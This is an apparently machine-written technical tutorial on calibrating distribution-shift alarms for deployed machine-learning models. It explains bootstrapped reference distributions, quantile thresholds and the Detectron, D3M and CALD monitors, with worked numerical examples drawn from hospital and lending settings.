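# Calibrating Distribution-Shift Alarms with Bootstrapped Reference Statistics and Quantile Thresholds

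## What a distribution-shift alarm decides

A distribution-shift alarm is a statistical check that compares a deployed machine-learning model's recent inputs with the kind of data on which developers trained and tested it, and alerts someone when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The check matters because a model's test results carry over only to data that resemble the test data. A model that worked well on a hospital's patients in 2018 may do much worse after the hospital changes its laboratory tests or a pandemic changes which patients arrive.

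Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that estimates, once a day, the chance that a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. The label for each prediction, which is whether the patient died, exists only after those two weeks, and someone then has to record it. When the researchers updated the model with new data, they went back 60 days to allow for such delays. If the model starts to fail on the first of March, it will keep making predictions every day, but anyone tracking its accuracy will lack complete outcomes for that day's patients until the middle of the month, and will need far more than one day's patients to tell a real decline from chance.

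The inputs, however, are available at once. At one of the hospitals, the numbers of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (a blood test for clotting) changed, and the researchers' monitor detected both changes without labels. Both hurt the model's performance. For patients with respiratory disease, for instance, its AUROC fell by 0.12. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing gives 0.5. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which might also have been a concern, but the switch produced no detectable shift.

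Labels can take much longer than two weeks to arrive. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next 12 months. The lender expects five defaults but has to wait a year to count how many occur. In other settings, labels never arrive unless somebody pays an expert to produce them. Because labels can be slow or expensive to get, there is interest in monitors that work on unlabeled inputs, such as D3M. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) also tests D3M on 14-day hospital mortality.

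### The decision as a hypothesis test

The model's training inputs came from a distribution P, and its current inputs come from a distribution Q. The monitor can't observe Q directly. It has only a batch of m recent inputs, and even two batches from the same distribution differ a little by chance. For example, one week's patients may be slightly older than the next week's. So the monitor has to decide whether a difference is too large to be explained by chance.

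Statisticians treat this decision as a test of a null hypothesis, a default claim that stands unless the data give strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is Q = P, meaning that the batch comes from the training distribution. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) tests this claim with its monitor, Detectron. "In-distribution" means only that the data come from P. The test needs no geometric boundary between normal and abnormal inputs, as *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out for its own monitor, CALD.

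The monitor reduces the batch to a single number, the statistic φ, and raises an alarm if φ lies beyond a threshold. Two probabilities describe how well this works:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of an alarm when Q = P.
- The detection rate (also the true positive rate, TPR, or the power of the test) is the probability of an alarm when Q has shifted in a way the designer wants to catch.

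The nominal level, α, is the false positive rate the designer aims for, often 5%. The actual rate may differ, and much of the theory of these alarms concerns the difference.

The false positive rate and the detection rate mean little without each other. A monitor that ignored its inputs and fired at random on one batch in twenty would have a rate of 5% for both. Real methods can perform this badly. Ginsberg and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard set of small photographs on which image classifiers lose accuracy. With batches of 50 images and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, one established method, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, raised an alarm on 4% of the shifted batches. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix such a method, because it would increase false alarms along with detections.

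The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis-prediction model in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. Those alerts were about patients, but staff can also start ignoring alarms about the model itself. A monitor that tests one batch a day at a false positive rate of 5% will produce about 18 false alarms a year, so repeated testing needs separate treatment.

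Rejecting Q = P is evidence that the inputs have changed. Whether the model has become less accurate is a separate hypothesis, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. For accuracy, their null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than some tolerance τ, and testing it directly requires labels. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because a small batch may contain too little information to reveal a real shift.

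### A batch is different from an input

Many tools for "out-of-distribution detection" judge one input at a time. They test whether that input would have been very improbable under P, which is useful if the model should decline to answer on strange cases. A distribution-shift alarm judges the batch as a whole. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of the data-testing library DataEval, calls this a "population-level question".

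A batch can show a shift even when every input in it is ordinary. An 85-year-old arriving from a nursing home is an ordinary patient on a general medicine ward, so a single-input detector should not flag one. But a week in which two thirds of the arrivals fit that description would be extraordinary at most hospitals. Conversely, one odd record in a batch of 500 is no sign of a shift, because a large pool of normal data always contains a few very odd records.

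### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

A model predicts labels Y from inputs X. The joint distribution of X and Y factors into P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), how likely each label is for a given input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a hospital might start seeing older patients, while patients with the same test results remain as likely to die as before. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with the same test results.

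If P(Y | X) changes while P(X) does not, any statistic that depends only on the inputs and the fixed model keeps the same distribution, so the probability of an alarm is still the false positive rate. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how this can happen in debt collection, where inflation or higher interest rates may reduce people's ability to repay without changing the attributes that the lender records about them. Checks on those attributes would not detect the change.

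A monitor of a model's inputs can raise an alarm under label shift as well as covariate shift, though the alarm doesn't show which kind occurred. In a pneumonia outbreak, for example, the proportion of patients with pneumonia rises, which textbooks class as label shift, but so does the number of coughing patients, which the monitor can detect. Ginsberg and colleagues' statement that covariate shift is the only kind one can identify without labels is therefore slightly too strong as a description of when alarms occur. In practice, it is hard to justify reading an alarm as pure covariate shift, because that assumes P(Y | X) has not changed, and Dolin and colleagues note that one usually cannot verify this without testing for it explicitly. Conclusions about accuracy take further assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026)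 notes that label-free methods of monitoring performance guarantee their error rates only if the model's stated probabilities are trustworthy in a suitable sense, and proposes collecting a small number of true labels instead.

### Quantiles and the bootstrap

To set a threshold, the designer needs to know how φ varies from batch to batch when the distribution hasn't changed. Measuring this directly would take thousands of fresh in-distribution batches, which is more data than designers usually have to spare. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap, which imitates fresh data by treating the sample as if it were the whole population and drawing new samples from it with replacement, so the same item can appear more than once.

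Here is a toy case. Five held-out patients have 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 abnormal laboratory results. A batch consists of two patients, and φ is their average. Drawing two patients with replacement gives 25 equally likely outcomes:

| First draw ↓ / second draw → | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
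| 9 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 9 |

These 25 averages are the reference distribution. Its 80% quantile is the smallest value that at least 80% of the averages do not exceed. Here it is 6, since 20 of the 25 averages are 6 or less. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever φ exceeds 6, then 5 of the 25 in-distribution draws trigger it, a false positive rate of 20%, which is far too high for practical use. The 96% quantile is 7, and only one draw exceeds it, so using 7 as the threshold lowers the rate to 4%. If two new patients have 6 and 8 abnormal results, their average of 7 triggers the alarm when the threshold is 6 but not when it is 7.

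With a pool of 1,000 patients and batches of 50 the table would have 10¹⁵⁰ entries, so in practice one draws a few hundred or a few thousand batches at random and uses their φ values as a stand-in for the complete list. Efron proposed this Monte Carlo shortcut in the original paper. (The paper's basic version draws samples as large as the original data, whereas a monitor draws batches of the size it will meet in deployment, usually much smaller than the pool.)

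The bootstrap's weak point is that it treats the sample as the population. It gives the right answer exactly when the two match, and otherwise its answer depends on which sample was drawn. Efron tested this by using the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of a median computed from 13 numbers. The correct value was 0.95. Over 200 repetitions, the estimates averaged 1.01, which is impressive for so little data, but their standard deviation from one sample to the next was 0.31. A designer calibrating an alarm has only one held-out pool, so they can't average out this variation.

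### Why not a fixed cutoff?

Industry practice often skips all this and uses a round number. Lenders have long relied on the population stability index (PSI), which sorts customers into k groups and adds up

(p̂ⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(p̂ⱼ / qⱼ)

over the groups, where qⱼ is the share of customers in group j when the lender built the model and p̂ⱼ is the share in the current batch. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is fine and one above 0.25 is serious.

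But the PSI of unshifted data depends on batch size. If the shares qⱼ are known exactly and nothing has changed, m times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten groups, a cutoff of 0.1 therefore gives a false positive rate of roughly 35% for batches of 100 customers, 2% for 200, and practically zero for 1,000. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same dependence. Its PSI monitor raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when batches held fewer than 200 examples, and the false alarms dropped abruptly as batches grew.

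As du Pisanie and colleagues observe, a significance test on a very large sample will flag changes too small to matter, while a fixed rule-of-thumb cutoff is at least applied to the size of the change. But a lender who uses such a cutoff has not chosen a false positive rate and probably doesn't know what it is.

For the PSI, one can fix this with the chi-squared formula, if it is scaled correctly. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) found that a wrong scaling factor raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 32% in a comparison of two samples of equal size. For newer monitors, no known formula gives the false positive rate, because their statistic comes from a learning procedure. Detectron trains fresh classifiers to contradict the deployed model on the batch while agreeing with it on the training data, and φ is the share of the batch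 on which they contradict it. That share depends on the network, the data and the length of training. Ginsberg and colleagues found that with too much training, the classifiers contradict the model on almost everything, shifted or not. A cutoff of 50% disagreement, for example, could therefore have a false positive rate anywhere between 0 and 100%. But one can always run the identical procedure on batches known to be in-distribution and look at the resulting values.

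How the threshold is set affects the false-alarm rate. *SynthSentry* (2026), a detector of machine-written text in the training data of language models, first set its threshold from the scores of the same 15 documents it used for its reference statistics. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. A bootstrap threshold from a separate pool of 100 documents brought the rate in every domain to between 4.4% and 6.7%. Because the pool size and the method changed together, the improvement can't be attributed to the bootstrap alone. The rates are also rough, since each of the three runs used only 30 test documents per domain.

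### The procedure in four steps

Detectron, D3M and CALD differ in their statistics but share this outline:

1. Hold out N in-distribution examples and keep them out of all training. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to a widely used software library, explains why: if any part of the detector has learned from the reference data, it may fit them too closely, and new data will then look different even when nothing has shifted.
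2. Resample. Draw m examples from this held-out pool, compute φ on them, return them to the pool, and repeat B times. The B values form the reference distribution, Φ.
3. Take the 1 − α quantile of Φ as the alarm threshold: for α = 5%, the value that 95% of the in-distribution batches do not exceed. (CALD's statistic falls under shift instead of rising, so its threshold is the α quantile at the lower end.)
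4. Compare. Collect m deployment inputs, compute φ on them with exactly the same settings, and raise an alarm if the result lies beyond the threshold.

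## The quantity the monitor computes on each batch

Almost any statistic will work in the four-step procedure if the only aim is a correct false positive rate. If the target rate is 5%, a monitor can meet it by raising an alarm at random on one batch in twenty, without using its inputs.

For calibration to work, the monitor must be able to compute φ without the batch's labels, and must compute it in exactly the same way on held-out and deployment batches. Anything that could affect the value must stay the same, such as the batch size, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the number of random draws. If a designer calibrates with 50 training steps and deploys with 60, the reference distribution describes a different statistic from the one the monitor computes in deployment.

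To be useful, φ must also tend to move in a known direction when a shift harms the model, so that the designer can put the whole 5% in one tail. For D3M, Nguyen and colleagues set the higher standard that the statistic should differ from its in-distribution values if and only if the model has deteriorated. No label-free statistic can fully meet that standard, because a change in P(Y | X) alone leaves the inputs unchanged. Detectron, D3M and CALD all try to approach it by measuring how easily the model's predictions on the batch can be contradicted.

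### Why disagreement is a sign of failure

Suppose the deployed classifier f and another classifier h are each wrong on at most 4% of inputs from P. Wherever they give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 8% of inputs from P. This limit need not hold on a shifted distribution Q. If they disagree on 30% of inputs from Q, their error rates on Q must add up to at least 30%, so we know without any true labels from Q that at least one of them has an error rate of at least 15% there.

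The quantity also doesn't identify which classifier is failing. Take a mortality model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52. Two rules fit those patients well, one in which risk rises steadily with age and another in which it levels off at 50. They give nearly the same predictions for the training population but very different ones for 85-year-olds. Their disagreement shows that the training data don't determine which rule is right for 85-year-olds. The deployed model may still be right, by luck or because its designers chose a sensible form for it.

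Ginsberg and colleagues build this idea into their definition of a harmful covariate shift, which is one where some set of models, all accurate on P, is more likely to disagree on Q than on P. The definition concerns what the training data leave undetermined, and harm in this sense coincides with a fall in accuracy only under further assumptions.

Disagreement also depends on which models are allowed. Ginsberg and colleagues give a toy example where the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. If the allowed models are all straight lines, those that fit the training data agree even on shifted points far from it, and a disagreement monitor will miss the shift. Quadratic models disagree on the distant points but not on nearby ones. Cubic and higher-order models disagree on both, so even a small shift counts as harmful. The straight-line case is the most worrying, although a model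 that simple would often do badly on ordinary test data too and might never be deployed.

### Detectron trains classifiers to disagree

Detectron trains the alternative classifiers, which Ginsberg and colleagues call constrained disagreement classifiers. Each belongs to the same model family as f and uses the same learning algorithm. It should perform about as well as f on new data from P while disagreeing with f on as much of the batch as possible.

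With two classes, one can train a classifier g to contradict f by flipping f's labels on the batch. With more classes there are several ways to disagree. An obvious approach is to penalize g for the logarithm of the probability it gives to f's label. But that logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep reducing the loss on an input that g has already flipped. Ginsberg and colleagues instead use the disagreement cross-entropy. If there are C classes and g gives class c the probability ŷ_c, the loss on an input x is

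ℓ̃ = −(1 / (C − 1)) · Σ ln ŷ_c, summed over every class c except f(x).

Suppose there are three classes and f predicts the third. If g gives the classes probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is 2.30. If g changes these to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the loss drops to 0.80. The loss reaches its minimum of ln 2, about 0.69, when g splits all its probability evenly between the first two classes. Whenever the loss is below ln 3, about 1.10, g no longer ranks f's class first.

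The full training loss combines this with the ordinary cross-entropy ℓ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that g gives to the true label:

[Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over the n training examples + λ · Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over the m batch inputs] / (n + m).

The weight λ is 1 / (m + 1), by a counting argument. Suppose g scores one point for each training example it gets right and λ points for each batch input on which it disagrees with f. For a batch of 50, disagreeing on every input adds 50/51 of a point, which is less than g would lose by getting one more training example wrong. So g should disagree with f only where it can do so without making more errors on the training data.

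The argument is based on counts of right and wrong answers, but the actual loss is continuous, so g can still give up some accuracy to disagree more. A large network can also memorize the batch, so too much training makes φ uninformative. Memorizing exceptions for ordinary inputs tends to damage predictions on other ordinary inputs, so Detectron checks g on separate validation data and stops training when g's accuracy falls more than five percentage points below f's. As a rough guide, Ginsberg and colleagues suggest limiting training so that g contradicts f on about half of an in-distribution batch, which leaves room for the rate to rise under shift.

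The complete calculation for one batch runs as follows:

1. Start g from f's own weights and train it with the loss above.
2. Remove from the batch every input on which g now contradicts f.
3. Train another classifier to disagree on the inputs that remain, and continue until none remain or there are five classifiers.
4. Set φ to the share of the original batch that the classifiers removed.

For example, if the first classifier disagrees with f on 12 of 50 inputs, the second on 5 of the remaining 38, the third on 2 of the remaining 33, and the last two on none, then φ = 19/50 = 0.38.

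Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it trained the classifiers to disagree on, which inflates φ even when nothing has shifted. Training on half the batch and measuring on the other half would avoid this, but a batch of ten would leave only five inputs for each. Ginsberg and colleagues instead apply the same training procedure to in-distribution batches, so the reference values are inflated too.

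The method also works for decision trees and other models that don't learn by gradient descent. For these, Detectron copies each batch input C − 1 times, gives each copy a different one of the labels f didn't predict, and weights each copy by 1 / (C − 1). A variant averages the probabilities from f and the trained classifiers and computes the entropy of that average for each input. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend the entropy variant for detecting shifts and the disagreement rate for ease of interpretation.

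### D3M samples predictions instead of training classifiers

Ideally, D3M would also find the classifier that disagrees most with f on the batch, among all classifiers that fit the training data. Nguyen and colleagues explain on the project's web page that this search is difficult, so they replace it with random sampling from a Bayesian model.

An ordinary neural classifier turns an input into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_c) by the sum of all of them. D3M's classifier has the usual network up to its last layer, but the last layer is Bayesian. For each input it gives a normal distribution over the logits instead of a single set of values:

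q(z | x) = Normal(μ(x), diag(σ²(x))).

Here μ(x) contains the mean logit for each class, and σ²(x) contains the variances. "Diag" means that the logits of different classes vary independently. The network learns μ(x) and σ²(x) from labeled training data. Its training objective favors logit draws that give the correct label high probability. It also penalizes deviation from a standard normal distribution, which discourages the variances from shrinking to zero.

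The model's official prediction for an input, ȳ, is the class with the highest softmax probability after averaging over this distribution. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the average with K = 5,000 draws. They then take another 5,000 draws to measure disagreement. For each draw k and each input i in the batch, D3M

- draws logits z from q(z | xᵢ),
- divides them by a temperature τ and applies the softmax, and
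- picks a label ŷᵢ at random with the resulting probabilities.

The disagreement rate of sample k is the fraction of the m inputs on which ŷᵢ differs from ȳᵢ, and φ is the highest of the 5,000 rates.

The monitor uses a temperature and random labels because a Bayesian last layer alone provides too little variety. Most logit draws favor the same class as the average does, so taking the top class from each draw would produce few disagreements. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. If the logits are 2 and 0, the second class has a probability of 12% at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 2. Nguyen and colleagues used τ = 1 on three of their four datasets and τ = 2 on the fourth, a set of lymph-node tissue images.

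### A D3M batch by hand

This example uses a batch of five patients and three posterior samples instead of 5,000. The model predicts that the third patient will die and the others will survive. Sampled labels that contradict these predictions are in bold.

| Patient | Model's prediction | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| 2 | survives | **dies** | survives | survives |
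| 3 | dies | dies | **survives** | dies |
| 4 | survives | survives | **dies** | survives |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Disagreement rate | | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0/5 = 0 |

The maximum is 0.4, so φ = 0.4. If the alarm threshold were 0.6, this batch would not trigger it.

Suppose the draw for patient 4 in sample 2 gave logits of 0.9 for survival and 0.3 for death. At τ = 1, the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or 35%, and the label "dies" was picked at random with that probability. At τ = 2, the probability would have been 43%.

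The maximum behaves very differently with 5,000 samples. If each sampled label has a 20% chance of contradicting the model, all five labels in a sample will do so with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 5,000 samples reaches φ = 1. With ten patients and the same 20% chance, φ is usually 0.7. With fifty patients it is about 0.42, or about 0.54 if the chance for each label is 30%.

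So φ can be far above the typical disagreement rate, and it depends heavily on the batch size and on K, so these settings must match between calibration and deployment. The calculation also shows that when the temperature is too high, every batch produces a φ close to 1, and the statistic can't separate shifted batches from unshifted ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a high temperature can give a perfect detection rate together with the maximum false positive rate.

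At τ = 1, a sampled label matches the official prediction with the probability the model assigns to that prediction. If the model is 80% confident, 20% of the sampled labels will contradict it. The algorithm draws the labels for different inputs independently, so the distribution of φ depends on the batch only through the model's confidence in each prediction. Because of this independence, the labels sampled for a batch need not match any single rule that fits the training data.

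D3M with τ = 1 therefore monitors for falling confidence. If a shift leads the model f to make confident mistakes, φ will not rise. Detectron might still catch such a shift, because its training can find a rule that fits the old data but differs from f even where f is highly confident.

In exchange, D3M avoids any training after deployment. Detectron needs the training data because each new classifier has to stay accurate on that data while it learns to disagree. D3M learned how much the model's logits may vary during the model's original training. For each new batch, it runs the inputs through the network once, draws random numbers and counts. The model's weights and official predictions do not change.

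### CALD measures what disagreement costs

D3M needs a Bayesian last layer trained for the task, so, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it doesn't work for models that classify from examples in a prompt. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL work this way. Their developers train them once, on millions of synthetic datasets. A user then supplies a table of labeled examples, called the support set, and some new rows, and the model predicts labels for the new rows without changing its weights. CALD monitors these models.

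CALD uses a second set of labeled in-distribution examples, the anchors, which don't overlap with the support set. For each batch, Nguyen and colleagues first record the model's own predictions. They then adjust only the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns its internal representation of a row into class scores. The adjustment takes 50 steps of gradient descent on the sum

average cross-entropy on the anchors + average disagreement cross-entropy on the batch.

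The anchor term uses true labels. The batch term is the Detectron loss, and its targets are the predictions recorded at the start. After the last step, φ equals the anchor term alone. CALD then restores the original decoder, so the deployed model stays the same.

CALD gives the whole batch as much weight as all the anchors together, whereas Detectron gives it less weight than a single training example. The two terms in CALD can therefore conflict, and φ measures how much the fit to the anchors worsens.

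A low anchor loss is a sign of distribution shift, so CALD's threshold sits at the lower end of the reference distribution. If the batch is in-distribution, its rows resemble the anchors. A decoder that contradicts its own mostly correct predictions on those rows will therefore tend to get the anchors wrong too, which keeps the anchor loss high. If the batch comes from a different distribution, the decoder's predictions on it can change without much effect on the anchors, and the anchor loss falls.

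The mathematics of one step makes this more precise. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the anchor and batch terms, meaning the directions in the space of decoder weights in which each term increases fastest. A step of size η moves the weights by −η(g_a + g_b), which changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η(‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_b).

With η = 0.001 and ‖g_a‖² = 4, the anchor loss falls by 0.004 in one step if the gradients are perpendicular (g_a · g_b = 0), but by only 0.001 if they conflict with g_a · g_b = −3. Over 50 steps at these rates, the gap would grow to 0.15.

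A two-class example shows why the gradients should conflict on in-distribution data. If the anchor patient survived, the anchor term raises the survival score for patients with similar features. If the batch contains a similar patient whom the model predicts will survive, the batch term lowers the survival score for nearly the same features. If the model predicts that a batch patient will die, the batch term pushes that patient's score toward survival. The two classes lie in opposite directions from the average patient, so the same change in weights pushes the anchor patient's score toward death, against the anchor term.

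Shifted data weaken the conflict in two ways. The internal features of a very unusual row tend to be nearly perpendicular to those of the anchors, so changing the weights along one set of features has little effect on the other. The model is also often less confident on such rows, and with two classes the batch term's push is proportional to the model's confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected anchor loss is lower under shift only when the shift is extreme. The condition in their theorem failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it, so the proof doesn't explain CALD's performance on realistic shifts. Their direct measurements are better evidence. On nine of the ten datasets, the gradients conflicted less on the shifted batches than on the unshifted ones.

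The mechanism will also cause CALD to raise unwanted alarms. The anchor loss can fall whenever a batch moves away from the anchors, even toward cases that the model handles well, while accuracy falls only if the shift moves inputs toward cases that the model gets wrong.

### Cost, stored data and randomness

| | Detectron | D3M | CALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable models | Any classifier, including decision trees | Neural classifiers with a Bayesian last layer | Tabular foundation models |
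| Work for each new batch | Up to five rounds of training | One pass through the network, then random draws | 50 training steps on the decoder |
| Data needed besides the batch | Labeled training and validation sets | Only the stored reference values | Support set and labeled anchors |
| Same batch, second run | φ can change with the random seed | φ can change with the random draws | φ stays the same |
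| Direction of alarm | High φ | High φ | Low φ |

Detectron requires the most computation, since a hospital that tests one batch a day would train up to five classifiers a day. Ginsberg and colleagues reduce the computation by starting from the deployed model's weights. For the tissue images, they also used a random 50,000 of the 302,436 training images in each pass. They argue that high-stakes uses such as healthcare justify the remaining computation. It hardly matters for small tables of patient records, where a tree model trains in seconds.

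D3M does most of its work before deployment. It is sensitive to its settings, and Nguyen and colleagues searched over them separately for each batch size. Once that work is done, a device with enough memory for the model can also run the monitor. CALD falls between the two because it trains on every batch, but it trains only the decoder, and briefly.

The data a monitor has to store can matter more than its computing time. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping its training records on every machine that runs the model, which would rule out Detectron there. D3M needs only the model and a list of past φ values. CALD needs labeled records, but the model already needs the support set to make predictions, so CALD adds only the anchors.

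Randomness within the calculation doesn't by itself invalidate the calibration, because the reference values contain the same kind of noise. But it widens the reference distribution, which makes small shifts harder to detect, and it can change the verdict on a single batch from one run to the next. In the earlier example of ten patients with a 20% chance of disagreement each, D3M would give φ = 0.7 on about two thirds of runs and 0.8 or more on most of the others. If the threshold lay between those values, the same ten patients could trigger an alarm on one run and not on another. CALD avoids this by keeping the support set and anchors fixed and using no random numbers in its training steps. The designer still selects the anchors at random, but only once, so an unrepresentative set affects every reference value and every later batch.

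## Building the reference distribution and setting the threshold

Suppose D3M returns φ = 0.42 for a batch of 50 patients. To tell whether that is high, the designer needs to compare it with the values D3M returns for batches of 50 patients from the training distribution, which calibration provides.

### The calibration algorithm

The inputs are a batch size m, a number of rounds B and a nominal level α.

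1. Reserve a pool of N in-distribution inputs. Keep them out of training, and also out of early stopping and the choice of settings. Detectron, for example, keeps its calibration pool separate from both its training data and its validation data.
2. Fix every setting of the monitor.
3. Draw m inputs from the pool at random with replacement, so that every pool input has a 1/N chance on every draw.
4. Compute φ on these m inputs, exactly as the monitor will in deployment.
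5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B values, using new random numbers each time.
6. Store all B values.
7. Sort them and take the 1 − α quantile as the threshold. With B = 1,000 and α = 5%, this is the 950th smallest value. For CALD, which raises an alarm on low values, it is the 50th smallest.

Detectron, D3M and CALD never use the true labels of the batch they are testing, so the calibration pool doesn't need labels either. A hospital could include recent patients whose outcomes it doesn't know yet, if it is confident that they come from the training distribution.

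The new random numbers in step 5 matter when the monitor itself is random. Detectron, for example, uses a different random seed in each calibration round. Storing all the values lets the designer change α later without repeating the calibration rounds, and a thousand numbers take up only a few kilobytes.

Some monitors can do most of the computation only once. D3M's network always gives the same means and variances for the same patient, so a designer can run the pool through the network, store the results and repeat only the random draws in each round. SWIFT's *Threshold*, a documentation page for a package that monitors tabular data, describes a similar shortcut. SWIFT converts each value of a feature into a measure of its effect on the model's predictions and reuses that conversion in every round. Detectron and CALD can't save as much computation because they train on each batch as a whole.

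Here is an example small enough to calculate exactly. A simple monitor compares the deployed model with one fixed second classifier, and φ is the number of inputs in the batch on which they disagree. They disagree on 20 of the 200 inputs in the pool. Each draw therefore has a 10% chance of picking a disagreement, and the count in a batch of 50 follows a binomial distribution:

P(count = k) = C(50, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

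where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 50 draws. The average is five disagreements. Higher counts have these probabilities:

| Disagreements in the batch | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 7 | 23.0% |
| 8 | 12.2% |
| 9 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.9% |

The 95% quantile is 9, because 94.2% of resampled batches have eight disagreements or fewer and 97.5% have nine or fewer.

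### Why the settings have to match

Suppose the designer calibrates this monitor with batches of 200 and measures disagreements as a share of the batch, so that batches of different sizes look comparable. The 95% quantile is 27 disagreements out of 200, or 13.5%. An alarm that fires above this threshold has a false positive rate of 4.3%.

The hospital then decides to test 20 patients at a time and keeps the same threshold. Three disagreements among 20 patients make 15%, which is enough for an alarm. An unshifted batch of 20 has three or more disagreements 32% of the time. The patients and the model are the same as before, but the share of disagreements varies more in small batches.

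The opposite mistake, calibrating with batches that are too small, makes the monitor insensitive. Batches of 20 give a threshold of 4 out of 20, or 20%. False alarms are then very rare, because fewer than 1 in 100,000 unshifted batches of 200 exceed that threshold. But if a shift doubles the disagreement rate to 20%, the monitor detects it in only 46% of batches, compared with 99% at the correct threshold of 13.5%.

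For D3M the mismatch is worse, because φ is the maximum over 5,000 samples and its typical value depends on the batch size m. If each sampled label has a 20% chance of contradicting the model, φ is usually about 0.31 for a batch of 200, and its 95% quantile is about 0.33. For a batch of 20, φ is almost always 0.5 or more. A D3M monitor calibrated at m = 200 and deployed at m = 20 would raise an alarm on nearly every batch.

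Nguyen and colleagues say that D3M's temperature τ and number of posterior samples should also be "the exact same" in calibration and deployment. For 50 inputs with logits of 2 and 0, the chance of a contradicting label is 12% at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 2. Calibrating at τ = 1 gives a threshold of about 0.34, but deploying at τ = 2 raises φ to about 0.5 for the same inputs, so every batch triggers an alarm.

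Changing the number of samples is a more tempting mistake because using fewer saves time. With 50 inputs and a 20% chance of contradiction, cutting the number from 5,000 to 100 lowers the typical φ from 0.42 to about 0.34. The threshold set with 5,000 samples, about 0.46, is then much too high. If a shift raises the chance of contradiction to 30%, the monitor detects it in nearly every batch with 5,000 samples but in fewer than half with 100.

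Another reason to match Detectron's in-distribution runs to its test runs is that it trains its classifiers on the whole batch at once. Whether they contradict the model on one patient depends on which other patients are in the batch, so results for different inputs are not independent. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the in-distribution runs must use the same sample size, learning rate and number of classifiers. They allow more freedom for methods that score each input separately, where they compared small test batches with 1,000 in-distribution images, or with 120 patients in the much smaller heart-disease dataset.

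CALD averages the batch term over the batch, so the typical φ should depend less on m. The spread of φ still grows as the batch shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Batches of 20 rows would have about 2.5 times the spread of the 128-row batches in CALD's main experiments. If φ is approximately normal and its mean stays the same, using the 128-row threshold on batches of 20 would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 26%.

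These results pose a problem for a hospital that wants to test each day's admissions, because the number of patients changes daily. The hospital could wait until it has m patients, which delays detection on quiet days, or calibrate separately for several batch sizes and use the matching threshold. The second option takes little computation for D3M but a lot for Detectron.

### How many rounds are enough

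With a finite number of rounds, the threshold depends partly on which batches the random draws happened to produce. Consider the ideal threshold, which a resampled batch exceeds with probability exactly α. Among B reference values, the number above it is binomial, so the fraction above it has a standard deviation of

√(α(1 − α) / B).

The designer doesn't know the ideal threshold, so they pick the point that a fraction α of the B bootstrap statistics exceed. The true probability of exceeding that point differs from α because of simulation error. For α = 5% and B = 100, this error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a designer who asks for 5% can easily get 3% or 7%. For B = 1,000, it's about 0.7 points.

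| | Detectron | D3M | CALD (main experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration rounds | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Work in all rounds together | Training up to 500 classifiers | Random draws for 1,000 batches | 2,500 training steps on the decoder |
| Simulation error at α = 5% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |

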